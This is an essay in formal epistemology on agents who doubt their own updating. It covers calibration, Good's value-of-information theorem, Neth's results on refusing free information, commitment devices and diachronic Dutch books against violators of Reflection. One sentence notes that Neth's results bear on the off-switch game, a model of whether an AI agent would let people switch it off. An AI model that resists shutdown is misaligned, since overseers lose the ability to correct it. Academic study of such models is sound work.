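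After correcting her credence from 0.9 to 2/3, Ann might wonder whether to check how reliable the corrected credence is, and then check that result too. Roush points out that each check needs a different record. To check the corrected credence, Ann needs a record of days on which she first felt 0.9 sure and then corrected herself to 2/3, not days on which she felt 2/3 sure from the start. There will be fewer relevant days at each step, so she soon has no evidence for another correction and should stop. Similarly, if Ann learns to allow for her overreaction as she forms her opinion, her old record no longer applies to her, and using it to correct that opinion would discount for the overreaction twice.

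### Reading yourself like an instrument

Statisticians had already worked out a similar approach to other people's credences. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, treat the mind as an instrument for measuring uncertainty. In their example, it rains on half the days when a meteorologist gives rain a probability of 2/3. His forecasts may still be informative if their users remember that "his 2/3 actually means 1/2".

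In the external approach, an investigator with coherent probabilities treats a subject's stated probability as data and updates on it. Ann can be the investigator today and treat her later self as the subject. She asks how much likelier a report of 0.9 is if the second flip lands heads than if it lands tails. By her prior, the first flip lands heads in 2/3 of the cases where the second lands heads, and in 1/3 of the cases where the second lands tails. When the first flip lands heads, she is equally likely to overreact whichever way the second lands. The report is therefore twice as likely if the second flip lands heads, which takes her from even odds to 2/3. This calculation doesn't use the number 0.9. If she always wrote 0.99 when she overreacted, or drew a star, she would still move to 2/3.

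Lindley and colleagues mainly study people whose stated probabilities don't fit together. A forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.4 on Monday, and 0.8 on Tuesday if Monday is wet, but give rain on both days 0.2 instead of the 0.32 that those numbers imply. They compare this to the problem of a surveyor whose measured angles and distances can't all be right. If each estimate carries some information that the others lack, reconciling them gives a more precise result than any single estimate. Surveyors can also reduce their errors by repeating their measurements, but people remember their previous answers, so Ann can't improve her estimate much by asking herself the same question ten times.

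After the first flip, Ann will have 2/3 written on her card but will feel 0.9 confident. She should stay at 2/3 rather than settle somewhere in between, because her feeling reflects only the flip, which the number on the card already takes into account. But suppose a doctor writes down beforehand what a test result would show, and then also examines the patient. Her later impression may reflect the patient's colour or breathing, which her note left out, so she has reason to give weight to both the note and the impression.

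### Errors that cancel

Reflection might still suit an agent whose errors are random. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's example of Rational Joe, who sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the support his evidence gives. Joe corrects the mistakes he notices and expects his overestimates and underestimates to balance. Green and Hitchcock hold that someone like this obeys Reflection. Briggs replies that most people know of faults they can't correct, so they would be unwise to imitate Joe. On Briggs's account, Joe obeys Reflection only by coincidence, when the positive and negative terms in D add up to zero.

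That coincidence has to occur separately for each later credence, and errors that balance overall will not generally produce it. Suppose Joe's evidence is equally likely to support a credence of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Whichever it supports, his credence is equally likely to end up 0.2 too low, exactly right or 0.2 too high, and his errors have no other connection with the truth.

| Joe's later credence | What his evidence might support | Average | Overshoot (D) |
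|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Joe's expected later credence is 0.5, the same as his present one, so he satisfies the expectation form. But he should fully trust his later credence only if it turns out to be 0.5. A high credence is more likely than a low one to include an upward error, so he should discount it even though he has no general tendency to exaggerate.

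Unlike a steady multiplier, random error also destroys information. If Joe ends up at 0.7, his evidence may support 0.5 or 0.7, and correcting to 0.6 will leave him wrong in both cases. He could learn how much to discount on average by keeping a record of his credences, but he would have to re-examine the evidence to find out what it supports in a particular case.

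## When is it better to act on your prior than to learn more?

Ann can discount a later credence only if she is still willing to once she has it. If she might not be, she has to decide before the first flip whether to look at all. The decision is easy for an agent who is certain she will conditionalize, because looking before she chooses can never lower her expected utility. Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credences.

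### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof of this in a 1967 note, in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should make new observations. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

Neth illustrates the idea with a race between horses A and B. You think each is equally likely to win, and a bet on either wins $1 or loses $2, so you should not bet now. But you also think A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, and B has a 3/4 chance if it is sunny. If you hear an accurate weather forecast first, you can bet on the horse that the weather will help, with an expected gain of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2, or $0.25.

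For the general proof, write U(f) for the expected utility of an act f by the agent's present credences, and U(f | E) for its expected utility by her present credences conditional on E. Let f* be the act that looks best now. Its expected utility is an average over the findings she might learn:

U(f*) = Σ p(E) × U(f* | E)

If she learns E before choosing, she can pick whichever act is best given E. That act is at least as good as f* given E, since f* is one of the acts she can pick. This holds for every E, so it also holds on average:

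Σ p(E) × max U(f | E) ≥ U(f*)

The two sides are equal only if f* is best whatever she learns. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. The government can't do worse by giving each US state its best tax regime than by imposing one regime on them all.

The assumption about updating enters when we interpret the left-hand side as the value of learning first. The left-hand side is the value of choosing, for each E, the act that is best by p(· | E). But the agent will choose the act that is best by the credences she has after learning, and she can be sure that this is the same act only if she is sure how she will update. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof requires her to be certain both that she will conditionalize and that she will then choose the best act. A prisoner is not certain that he will conditionalize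 on what he observes if he expects a villain to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite. A compulsive loser conditionalizes correctly but then picks the worst act, so he lacks the certainty that he will choose the best one.

The information must also be free, meaning that learning it doesn't change the available acts or the values of their outcomes. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for Abbott. Costello is sure that it is dry because he lit it earlier, but lighting it also made it unusable.

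### Two sets of bets

Neth describes two sets of bets that Ann might be offered. In the first, she knows that the coin is fair. She may bet on heads or tails for the second flip, or not bet. A bet wins $1 if correct and loses $2 if not. She can choose now or after seeing the first flip. She has credence ε that seeing it will make her commit the gambler's fallacy, in which case she will become 0.9 confident that the second flip will differ from the first.

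If she conditionalizes, she will stay at 1/2 and not bet. If she commits the fallacy, she will value a bet on the opposite side at $0.70 and take it. By her present credences, that bet is worth −$0.50. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 to her, while choosing now is worth zero. If ε is 1/4, she should pay up to 12.5 cents to avoid seeing the first flip. She should refuse to look however small ε is, because the first flip gives her no information about the second.

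The second set of bets uses the coin of unknown bias, so the first flip is informative. Ann can make a modest bet on either side, which wins or loses $1, or a large bet, which wins $2 or loses $10. She can also decline to bet. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is zero. If she sees heads and conditionalizes, a modest bet on heads is worth 2/3 − 1/3, or $0.33. If she overreacts, she makes the large bet on heads, which by her present conditional credences is worth 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $10, or −$2. A first tail has the same effect on bets on tails, so the value of looking is

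(1 − ε) × 1/3 + ε × (−2) = 1/3 − 7ε/3.

This is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. (At a credence of exactly 0.9, the modest and large bets tie at $0.80, so the example requires Ann to break the tie in favour of the large bet or to end up slightly more confident than 0.9.)

The threshold is what the information would be worth if she were sure to conditionalize, 1/3, divided by how much worse off she expects to be if she overreacts than if she conditionalizes, 7/3. That gives 1/7, or about 0.14. On the squared measure of accuracy, she should have looked unless ε was above about 0.51. The threshold is much lower here because overconfidence leads her to make the large bet, on which she can lose a lot. Without the large bets, she would make the same modest bet at 0.9 as at 2/3, so she would lose nothing by overreacting. Whether Ann should look therefore depends both on how likely she is to overreact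 and on which bets she will be able to make if she does.

Bayesian lore includes what Wheeler calls Good's Principle, which holds that apparent exceptions to the rule always involve a hidden cost of learning. Looking is free for Ann in Good's sense, which requires only that it change neither her options nor their payoffs. Her risk of a bad update could still be called a hidden cost. But if the effect of information on her judgment counts as a cost, the principle avoids counterexamples only in a form she can't use to decide whether to look.

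### Committing before the flip

In Neth's example, Ann can either choose now or see the first flip and then choose. Suppose she can also program a computer to make a modest bet on whichever side the first flip shows. That bet has a 2/3 chance of winning, so it is worth $0.33 whatever the value of ε.

| What Ann does | Value | ε = 0 | ε = 1/20 | ε = 1/7 | ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses now, ignoring the first flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
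| Looks, then chooses | 1/3 − 7ε/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Commits now to a modest bet on whatever the first flip shows | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Choosing now relies only on her credence of 1/2 and ignores the evidence. Committing uses her conditional credences, as her card was meant to, and her later self can't overrule it. When ε is 1/4, refusing to look saves her $0.25 compared with looking, but committing gains her another $0.33.

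Ahmed and Salow defend a principle they call Conditionality, on which a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. Suppose she has to bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain. She can choose among four policies: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, or tails only if it rains. These include her two original options, so having the extra ones can't make her worse off. She need not learn the answer herself, since a computer could, for example, make her bet depend on what the coin is made of without telling her.

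This principle needs much weaker assumptions than Good's theorem. The agent has to be able to rank her options consistently, but she doesn't have to maximize expected utility. She also doesn't have to trust her later self, because her later self has no decisions left to make.

It also suggests a way for modest agents to keep most of Good's theorem. The left-hand side of the inequality equals the value of the best commitment, so the proof shows that committing to the best response to each finding is never worse than choosing now. A modest agent can accept this, because she doubts only that she would choose those responses if she looked first.

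### Neth's theorems

To value information for an agent who may not conditionalize, Neth separates the credences that will determine her choice from those by which she evaluates it. She predicts what she would choose after each finding, using whatever she knows about how she updates. She then values those choices by her present conditional credences. The general value of information is

Σ p(E) × [Σ p(choose f | E) × U(f | E)] − max U(f),

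where the inner sum runs over the acts she might choose after learning E. The formula in this form relies on an assumption about her errors that Neth calls Evidential Independence. If she is certain that she will conditionalize, the general value is the same as Good's.

Neth proves two further results. The first is that every modest agent faces a negative value of information for some set of acts. The proof constructs a bet that the agent will accept only if she updates badly. Suppose Ann's credence in a second head should move to 2/3 after a first head, but might move to 0.9. Neth would offer her a bet on a second head that breaks even at a probability between these numbers and is void if the first flip lands tails. A bet that wins $1 or loses $4 breaks even at 0.8. With a credence of 2/3, she would value it at −$0.67 and decline it, but with a credence of 0.9, she would value it at $0.50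 and accept. Her credence that the first flip will land heads is 1/2, and her credence that she will then move to 0.9 is ε. If her only alternative is not to bet, looking at the first flip is therefore worth −ε/3.

The second result is that doubt about updating never raises the value of information. After any finding, the agent expects an average of the values of the acts she might choose, which cannot exceed the value of the best one. Both results count against a premise of other work, including the off-switch game, a model of whether an AI agent would let people switch it off.

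The first result also requires Utility Richness, Neth's term for the assumption that there are outcomes at every level of utility between a lower and an upper limit. This ensures that a suitable bet exists even if the correct and mistaken credences are very close together. The assumption is mild, because lotteries between a good outcome and a bad one can supply the levels in between.

Evidential Independence is more demanding. It requires that, given what the agent has learned, whether she updates badly is unrelated to which act is actually best. Neth's example of a violation is a clairvoyant who sees a fair coin land heads and foresees that it will land tails next. She fails to conditionalize on what she saw, but she bets better as a result.

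We can calculate the size of this effect for Ann's second set of bets. If she overreacts only when the two flips will match, she makes the large bet only when it will win, and looking is worth 1/3 + ε, which is more than if she were sure to conditionalize. If she overreacts only when the flips will differ, looking is worth 1/3 − 9ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/27. The same overall probability of overreacting can therefore make looking either better or much worse than Neth's formula implies.

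Independence is reasonable for Ann because a first head gives her no information about the second flip. It is less reasonable for the doctor who writes down what a test result would show before she examines the patient. If the doctor departs from her note because of something it left out, her departures may track the truth, and she would lose that information by committing to the note.

### How much does a small doubt matter?

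One could defend Good by saying that we can be very confident, though not certain, that we will conditionalize. Neth correctly replies that any positive probability of failure is enough for the theorem. But the theorem establishes only that there is some choice for which the agent should avoid the information, and she may never face that choice. If Ann's ε were 1/100, looking would still be worth $0.31 to her with the second set of bets, though it would cost her half a cent with the first.

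The required bet may also be very contrived. If Ann's only fault is that she might round 2/3 to 0.667, the bet must break even at a probability between those two numbers. A bet that wins $1 or loses $2.001 would do, but by her present credences, her expected loss from taking it after a first head is only about a thirtieth of a cent. A small error, like a small chance of error, matters only when the stakes are high or the information is of little value.

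Whether an agent overreacts or underreacts to evidence also matters. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2023) shows that an agent who overreacts can face choices in which the expected loss from looking is arbitrarily large, because the stakes can be raised without limit. But an agent who underreacts is never worse off with information than without it. In a choice between two acts, the worst she can do is stay with the one she would have chosen without looking.

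Neth's theorem covers underreaction as well, but it is compatible with Whitmeyer's result. Whitmeyer's payoffs depend only on what the evidence is about, here the second flip, whereas the payoffs of Neth's bets can also depend on the evidence itself. Suppose Ann might raise her credence in heads only to 0.55 after a first head, which leaves her credence in tails at 0.45 instead of 1/3. Neth's method then gives a bet on tails that wins $3 or loses $2 and is void unless the first flip lands heads. She would refuse it before looking and wrongly accept it if she underreacted to heads. This can't happen with a bet on tails whose payoffs don't depend on the first flip. If she would accept such a bet at 0.45, she would already have accepted it at 1/2, before looking.

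Underreaction can still give someone a reason to prefer less detailed information. In an example from Whitmeyer, an agent has a credence of 1/2 that a gamble will win. It wins 20 or loses 30, so she should take it if her credence is above 0.6. When she gets evidence, her credence always moves half as far as it should. A summary report will justify a credence of either 0 or 3/4, and a detailed report divides the good news into cases that justify 5/8 and 7/8. Good news in the summary moves her to 5/8, so she rightly takes the gamble. The weaker good news in the detailed report moves her only to 9/16, so she wrongly declines. The summary is worth 5 to her and the detailed report about 4.6, though an agent who conditionalized would get 5 from either.

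Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Weak evidence also has the least to offer someone who conditionalizes. This suggests that people should be most wary of free information when it is weak but could provoke a drastic and harmful response. Refusing strong evidence is harder to justify, because its benefits are larger and the usual error, underreaction, is less harmful.

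### Could Ann look and then ignore what she saw?

If Ann thinks she may overreact, it seems she could look anyway and disregard the result if it doesn't help. Neth raises this objection in the case of the stranger at the racetrack, asking how listening could harm you if you are free to ignore what he says.

But Ann will decide whether to ignore the result only after she has seen it. If she is 0.95 confident of a second head by then, the large bet will look worth $1.40 to her and the modest one only $0.90, so following her card will seem to cost her 50 cents. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth says that an agent in a similar position lacks perfect control over her future self, so a sequence of choices that requires her future self's cooperation may not be an option for her now. Decision theorists call Ann a sophisticated chooser because she predicts what she will do later and plans around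 it.

The objection is right that a bad update does no harm unless she acts on it. Suppose that when she overreacts, she still has a probability c of following the card, and that whether she follows it is also unrelated to how the second flip lands. Her chance of making the large bet is then ε(1 − c), and she should look if this is below 1/7. With ε at 1/4, she should look if she is more than 3/7 likely to follow the card. If she were certain to follow it, looking would be as good as committing.

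So "look, then ignore it" is good advice only for someone with enough self-control to stick reliably to a rule that no longer seems right to her, since otherwise she will drop the rule in exactly the cases she wrote it for.

### Paying for commitment

*An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating* (Epstein 2006) describes an agent who knows that she won't update as her present credences recommend, and who plans accordingly. She first chooses a menu of acts for each signal she might receive. She then sees the signal, picks an act from the corresponding menu, and learns the outcome. Her choice of menus reveals how she expects to update.

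The agent has two priors. Her commitment prior, p, guides her when she can settle everything in advance. After she sees the signal, s, she is tempted to act as though she had held a different prior, q, all along. The strength of the temptation is α. She ends up choosing as if her credences were a compromise:

[p(· | s) + α × q(· | s)] / (1 + α)

Resisting temptation also reduces the agent's utility by α times the difference in expected utility, calculated with q, between the most tempting act on the menu and the act she chooses.

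Suppose that after a first head, Ann is tempted to act as though a second head were certain, and α is 1. Her compromise credence is halfway between 2/3 and 1, or 5/6. At 5/6 the modest bet looks worth $0.67 and the large bet nothing, so she makes the right choice. But if a second head were certain, the large bet would win $2 and the modest one only $1, so resisting the large bet costs her the equivalent of $1. The modest bet is worth about $0.33 at a credence of 2/3, which leaves her with about −$0.67 overall. She would pay up to $1 beforehand to have someone remove the large bet, even though she would never take it. In Neth's account, by contrast, an option can harm her only if she chooses it.

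Epstein's 2005 working paper gives the example of an investor who may receive bad news about stocks. She now thinks that the right response would be to hold a mixture of stocks and bonds, but she expects to panic and want to sell all her stocks. She is therefore willing to pay an investment manager to hold her to the mixture. She might also want this commitment if bad news made her more averse to risk, but Epstein rules out that explanation by assuming that the news changes only her beliefs about the stocks.

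Epstein does not regard the change of prior as a mistake. His model has no objectively correct prior, and he thinks the agent is entitled to see the world differently once time has passed or a signal has arrived. Neth's Ann, by contrast, thinks that her later self would misread the evidence. This difference hardly affects what either agent should do beforehand, because both evaluate their later choices by their present credences. It matters more to an adviser, who may have no reason to side with the investor's earlier self if neither self is mistaken.

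The model also provides a possible way to tell whether people foresee their errors. Someone who will overreact but doesn't foresee it has no reason to pay for commitment, so willingness to pay is evidence of foresight. Epstein knew of no definitive evidence that people are this self-aware and treated self-awareness as a working hypothesis. A later paper, *Non-Bayesian updating*, extends the model to many periods and allows the agent to give too much weight to either her prior or the data.

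### Blind grading, medical tests and share prices

Neth suggests that modesty explains why people sometimes avoid information. A teacher may grade without seeing names because she might treat George's A on his first paper as stronger evidence about his second than it is. A patient who learns that a blood marker has risen but is still within the normal range may mistake random variation for a trend and ask for more tests. An investor who checks her portfolio every day may read too much into small movements and trade when she shouldn't.

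Each of these habits has other possible explanations. Patients may avoid tests because they distrust doctors or fear bad news, and investors may find daily prices stressful. Graders may choose blind grading because it is fairer. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz uses the example of an applicant's sex to discuss an apparent conflict between the norm of using all one's evidence and political demands for anti-discrimination. Someone who accepts those demands could favour blind assessment even if she were certain that every assessor would conditionalize. Neth concedes that no argument conclusively shows modesty to be the right explanation, but finds it especially plausible in these cases.

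A school that requires blind grading is also deciding what its teachers may see. Neth notes that Good showed in 1974 that his own argument does not extend to deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing. The school may disagree with its teachers about what a student's name is evidence of, even if neither the school nor the teachers doubt their own updating.

Offering people a commitment could help show why they refuse information. If a patient refuses a test only because she might overreact, she should accept it when a rule fixed in advance determines her treatment. If she can't bear to hear bad news, she should still refuse, unless the doctor can apply the rule without telling her the result. Similarly, an investor who avoids checking prices only because she might trade badly should be willing to check them while her money is locked away, but not if she finds the prices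 themselves stressful.

Modesty may also explain why people avoid manipulators who say only true things. If a stranger at the racetrack chooses his words to influence her, someone who is sure she will conditionalize can allow for that, so listening will do her no harm in expectation. But if she suspects that she will be charmed instead of allowing for his motives, Neth advises her not to listen.

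### Reasons that don't depend on modesty

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. Philosophers have questioned several of its assumptions, including that the agent is certain she will conditionalize.

Another assumption is that the possible findings form a partition. Ahmed and Salow discuss a case where they don't. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance tells you where it points only to within one position on either side. Before looking, you think odd and even numbers are equally likely. If the hand points to 53, you learn only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you become 2/3 confident that the number is even, when it is odd. If the hand points to an even number, you become 2/3 confident that it is odd. If you can pay 60 cents for a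 ticket that pays $1 for the correct answer, looking will always lead you to buy a losing ticket.

You can foresee this even if you are certain that you will conditionalize, so you should not look. The possible findings overlap, and when you get one, you can't tell which it is. Many philosophers deny that evidence can work like this. Ahmed and Salow reply that this denial is at least not obviously correct, and that Good's theorem should not depend on it if the theorem is supposed to be a platitude. Even if they are right, a glance could be worthwhile if it left you much more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours. The clock resembles the ambiguous evidence that Dorst and colleagues consider when they ask which sources deserve deference. They answer with a principle called Total Trust.

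People who are more averse to risk than expected utility theory allows may also have reason to avoid information. In the standard example, from the economist Maurice Allais, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and a person faces two separate choices. The table shows the prizes in millions of dollars.

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
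| First choice: B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice: C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice: D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C, because D guarantees a million. Suppose they can find out before choosing whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each choice pay the same, so the information makes no difference to them. If it isn't, A and C offer the same prizes, and so do B and D, so they can no longer prefer both A to B and D to C. They must then give up their current preference in at least one of the two choices. In that choice, they should want to avoid the information, and someone could charge them for withholding it.

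A person's credences are imprecise when a set of probability functions represents her opinion, as in Weatherson's parliament. Many of the proposed decision rules for imprecise credences also permit or require her to refuse free information.

Bayesians often treat this as an objection to the rival theories. Neth replies that the objection is much weaker because expected utility theory has the same consequence for modest agents. But the reasons differ. Ann refuses to look because she might reason badly, and she would gladly look if she were sure she would reason well. The Allais chooser may refuse even if she is certain she will reason perfectly.

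## Does distrust of your future self make you incoherent?

Ann would pay to stop her later self from making certain bets. Someone who deals with her before and after the first flip may therefore be able to profit from the difference between her present and later credences. Bayesians have often treated being exploitable in this way as a sign of incoherence. If they are right about Ann, her doubts about her own updating are irrational, however good her evidence for them is.

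### Bets that guarantee a loss

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) gives a simple example of a Dutch book, a set of seemingly fair bets that together guarantee a loss. Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are. He will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if they all are, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if they aren't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he spends £1.10 to get £1 back. Someone who bets on heads without knowing that a fair coin has already landed tails also loses her money, but her credences didn't guarantee the loss.

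Alan makes both bets at once. Van Fraassen argued in 1984 that a bookie who can bet at two different times can do the same to anyone who violates Reflection. Ann violates it because, on the supposition that she will be 0.9 confident of a second head, she is now only 2/3 confident of one. With ε at 1/4, her credence that she will reach 0.9 is 1/8. Briggs gives a general recipe for the book, which in Ann's case requires three bets:

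1. Before the first flip, Ann sells the bookie a ticket for $160. It pays $240 if the second flip lands heads, but the sale is void unless she becomes 0.9 confident of a second head.
2. Also before the first flip, she makes a side bet that wins her $49 if she becomes 0.9 confident of a second head and loses her $7 if she doesn't.
3. After the first flip, if she is 0.9 confident of a second head, the bookie offers to sell her an identical $240 ticket for $216, and she buys it.

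Each bet looks fair to Ann when the bookie offers it, because $160 is 2/3 of $240, $216 is 0.9 of $240, and a 1/8 chance of winning $49 balances a 7/8 chance of losing $7.

| | Ann reaches 0.9, second flip heads | Ann reaches 0.9, second flip tails | Ann does not reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$80 | +$160 | 0 |
| Side bet | +$49 | +$49 | −$7 |
| Third bet | +$24 | −$216 | no offer |
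| Total | −$7 | −$7 | −$7 |

She loses $7 even if she conditionalizes perfectly. The loss is the value of the ticket, times her credence that she will reach 0.9, times the gap between 0.9 and 2/3.

The bookie must find out Ann's later credence when she has it, but he doesn't need to know it in advance. Mahtani points out that a bookie with advance knowledge could exploit sensible people. Suppose someone is 1/2 confident in the morning that rain will stop the cricket, and 3/4 confident by lunchtime because dark clouds have gathered. A bookie who foresaw this could pay her 50p in the morning for a ticket that pays £1 if rain stops the cricket, then sell it back to her at lunchtime for 75p. She would lose 25p only because he knew something she didn't.

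Ann would not improve her prospects by foreseeing the book and refusing the first two bets if she would still accept the third whenever she is 0.9 confident. By her present credences, the third bet loses $56 on average, and she has a 1/8 chance of making it, so she already expects to lose $7. The first two bets are fair, and they only turn this expected loss into a certain one. The loss comes from the bad bet she would make after overreacting, and she would pay up to $7 now for a commitment not to make it.

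### Which credences are at fault?

Van Fraassen concluded that a coherent person must obey Reflection, so Ann should change what she believes now. This is hard to accept in the case of LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly. Someone who is certain that she will take it, and who now gives herself a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to fly, would accept 10 cents today for a ticket that pays $100 if she can fly, then buy it back for $99 tomorrow. She would lose $98.90 whether or not she can fly. She could prevent this by becoming 99% confident today that she can fly, but that would be a worse mistake than losing the money.

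Christensen replied in 1991 that credences held at different times don't have to cohere. As Briggs reports his view, believing a claim and its negation at the same time is a fault, but believing the claim on Monday and its negation on Tuesday is no worse than two people disagreeing. On this view, the book against Ann doesn't show that anything is wrong with her. But then no book with bets made at different times can support conditionalization, and the best-known argument for that rule, David Lewis's, uses a book almost identical to Ann's.

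Briggs replies that people need some coherence over time to reason and plan. A person's earlier and later selves should cohere more than two strangers do. The requirement must let her change her mind, but it should rule out policies for doing so that make no sense from her present point of view.

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, rejects even this. He argues that what a person should believe at any time depends only on her mental state then, and that in judging her rationality we should treat her earlier self like any other person. He argues partly from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York destroys a woman's body while creating exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But we don't have to settle this to work out what each duplicate should believe, because that depends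 on her evidence.

Hedden treats a Dutch book spread over time as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two selves. In the original dilemma, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose the bookie adds a cent to each of his offers. Ann's earlier self gains by accepting the first two bets, whatever her later self does, and her later self gains by accepting the third if she is 0.9 confident. Yet both would be better off if both refused. Hedden concludes that neither self need be irrational, and that the loss results from their different beliefs. He recognises that a person's two selves, unlike the prisoners, usually care about each other, but he doesn't think this undermines the comparison.

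Ann's overreaction is still a mistake on Hedden's view. If one flip doesn't support a credence of 0.9, she shouldn't have that credence, whatever she believed earlier. But his view makes it harder to explain why changing one's mind for no reason seems irrational in itself. He describes a physicist who switches between four interpretations of quantum mechanics in a single day, and says the physicist's fault is failing to believe what the evidence supports. This explanation works if a body of evidence supports just one set of credences. If it permits several, the physicist's credences might be permissible at every moment, and Briggs's point about planning becomes more persuasive. Ann doesn't need to settle this, because neither Briggs nor Hedden thinks she must trust her later self.

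### Incoherence or self-doubt

Briggs thinks that some Dutch books reveal incoherence and others only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are incoherent. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because the two can't both be true. Someone who believes *that* she believes both is not thereby incoherent, because people can have contradictory beliefs, but she must be wrong about something. If she has both beliefs, one of them is false, and if she doesn't, she is wrong about what she believes.

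Briggs proposes a test to tell the two kinds of book apart. We take the bets a person actually accepts and ask what those bets would pay out in other possible cases, including cases where she would have had different credences and refused them. The book reveals incoherence if the bets would lose money in all these cases, and self-doubt if they would lose money only in the cases where she would accept them.

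If Ann conditionalizes, she accepts only the first two bets and loses $7. But those two bets would have won her $209 if she had become 0.9 confident of a second head and the second flip had landed tails, so by this test she is only self-doubting.

If Ann were instead sure to move to 0.9 after a first head, the bookie would not need bets on her own credences. He could make the first two bets depend on the first flip landing heads, change the side bet to $28 either way, and offer the third bet after a first head. She would lose $28 however the coin landed. Briggs assumes that people don't mistake their evidence, and so considers only cases in which what the person has learned is true. Ann would lose in all of them, so this book would reveal incoherence.

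The bookie can't do this to Ann as she is, because she might conditionalize. If she does, she will judge every bet about the coin, before and after the first flip, by a single set of credences and its conditional credences. Bets that are all fair by one set of credences can't together lose money in every case. The bookie can guarantee himself a profit from her doubt only by betting with her about what she will later believe.

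Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, shows that Briggs's test goes wrong if the person will know her later credence. Suppose Ann conditionalizes and notices that she is not 0.9 confident of a second head. This is now part of her evidence, so the test excludes the case in which she would have won $209. She loses in every remaining case, so by this test she is incoherent, but knowing what she thinks can hardly make a reasonable doubt incoherent.

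In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted this result, arguing that a coherent person must know for certain that she will conditionalize, rather than do so by luck. Mahtani replies with the example of a chess spectator. A master tells her that one player can force checkmate in two moves. She works quickly through the possible moves and correctly identifies the player, but isn't quite sure that she reasoned correctly. It would be unreasonable to call her incoherent. Briggs's concession would also make everyone who is modest about updating incoherent, which defeats the purpose of separating incoherence from self-doubt. The test therefore fails, though the distinction may still be a good one.

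Mahtani later proposed that a book reveals incoherence only if it loses money under every interpretation of the non-logical words in the bets. Alan's book meets this test because he loses whatever "whales" means, but Ann's loss depends on the meaning of "credence". If that word meant half of what it does, her first bet could be void while the third went ahead. Rescorla objects that people bet on what sentences actually mean, so other possible meanings are irrelevant. Mahtani also notes the awkward result that her test counts anyone who doubts "There are at least two things" as incoherent, since the sentence contains only logical words. She could avoid this by limiting what the bookie knows about the world.

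### What if someone mistakes Ann's credence?

Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that people who violate Reflection are not certain to lose. The bookie has to know whether Ann is 0.9 confident of a second head, and he could be wrong. If he wrongly thinks she isn't, he won't offer the third bet, and Ann wins $209 if the second flip lands tails.

The bookie can get around this by offering the third bet whichever way the first flip lands, but making it void unless Ann is 0.9 confident of a second head. If she knows her own credence, she will consider the bet fair when that credence is 0.9 and harmless otherwise, so she has no reason to refuse it.

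Rescorla also denies that people always know their own credences. A defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty may convince himself that he isn't confident. Rescorla therefore counts a loss as sure only if it occurs even when the person is certain of something false, including something false about herself. He proves that, by this standard, a person who conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability is not open to a Dutch book, even if she violates Reflection, whereas anyone who updates by another rule is open to one. Suppose a person conditionalizes on the claim that she is 0.9 confident of a second head. If her credence in a second head given that claim was 2/3, she will end up with a credence of 2/3 while certain that it is 0.9. She will then refuse to pay $216 for the ticket, so the Dutch book fails.

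Rescorla admits that this is an unusual way to learn something. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that there may be a good Dutch book argument against someone who violates Reflection and couldn't possibly be mistaken about her later credences. This doesn't worry him, because no such people exist. But this is an uncomfortable defence of Ann. She is afraid of overreacting, not of failing to notice how confident she is. If her doubt is reasonable, it should still be reasonable when she can tell exactly how confident she is.

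### An agent who expects to be at 3/4

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine the role of a person's knowledge of her own credences. In their example, an agent has a credence of 1/2 that a coin will land heads. She will become certain of heads if it lands heads and stay at 1/2 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which violates Reflection.

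If she is still unsure tomorrow, she ought to realise that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst give two explanations of why she might not. One is that her opinions are unstable. She knows that she is unsure, but starts to take seriously a possibility she had ruled out, that the coin landed heads and she failed to become certain of it. The other is that she doesn't know her own credences. After tails, she gives credence 1/2 to the possibility that the coin landed heads and she is certain of it, so she can't use her uncertainty as evidence that it landed tails.

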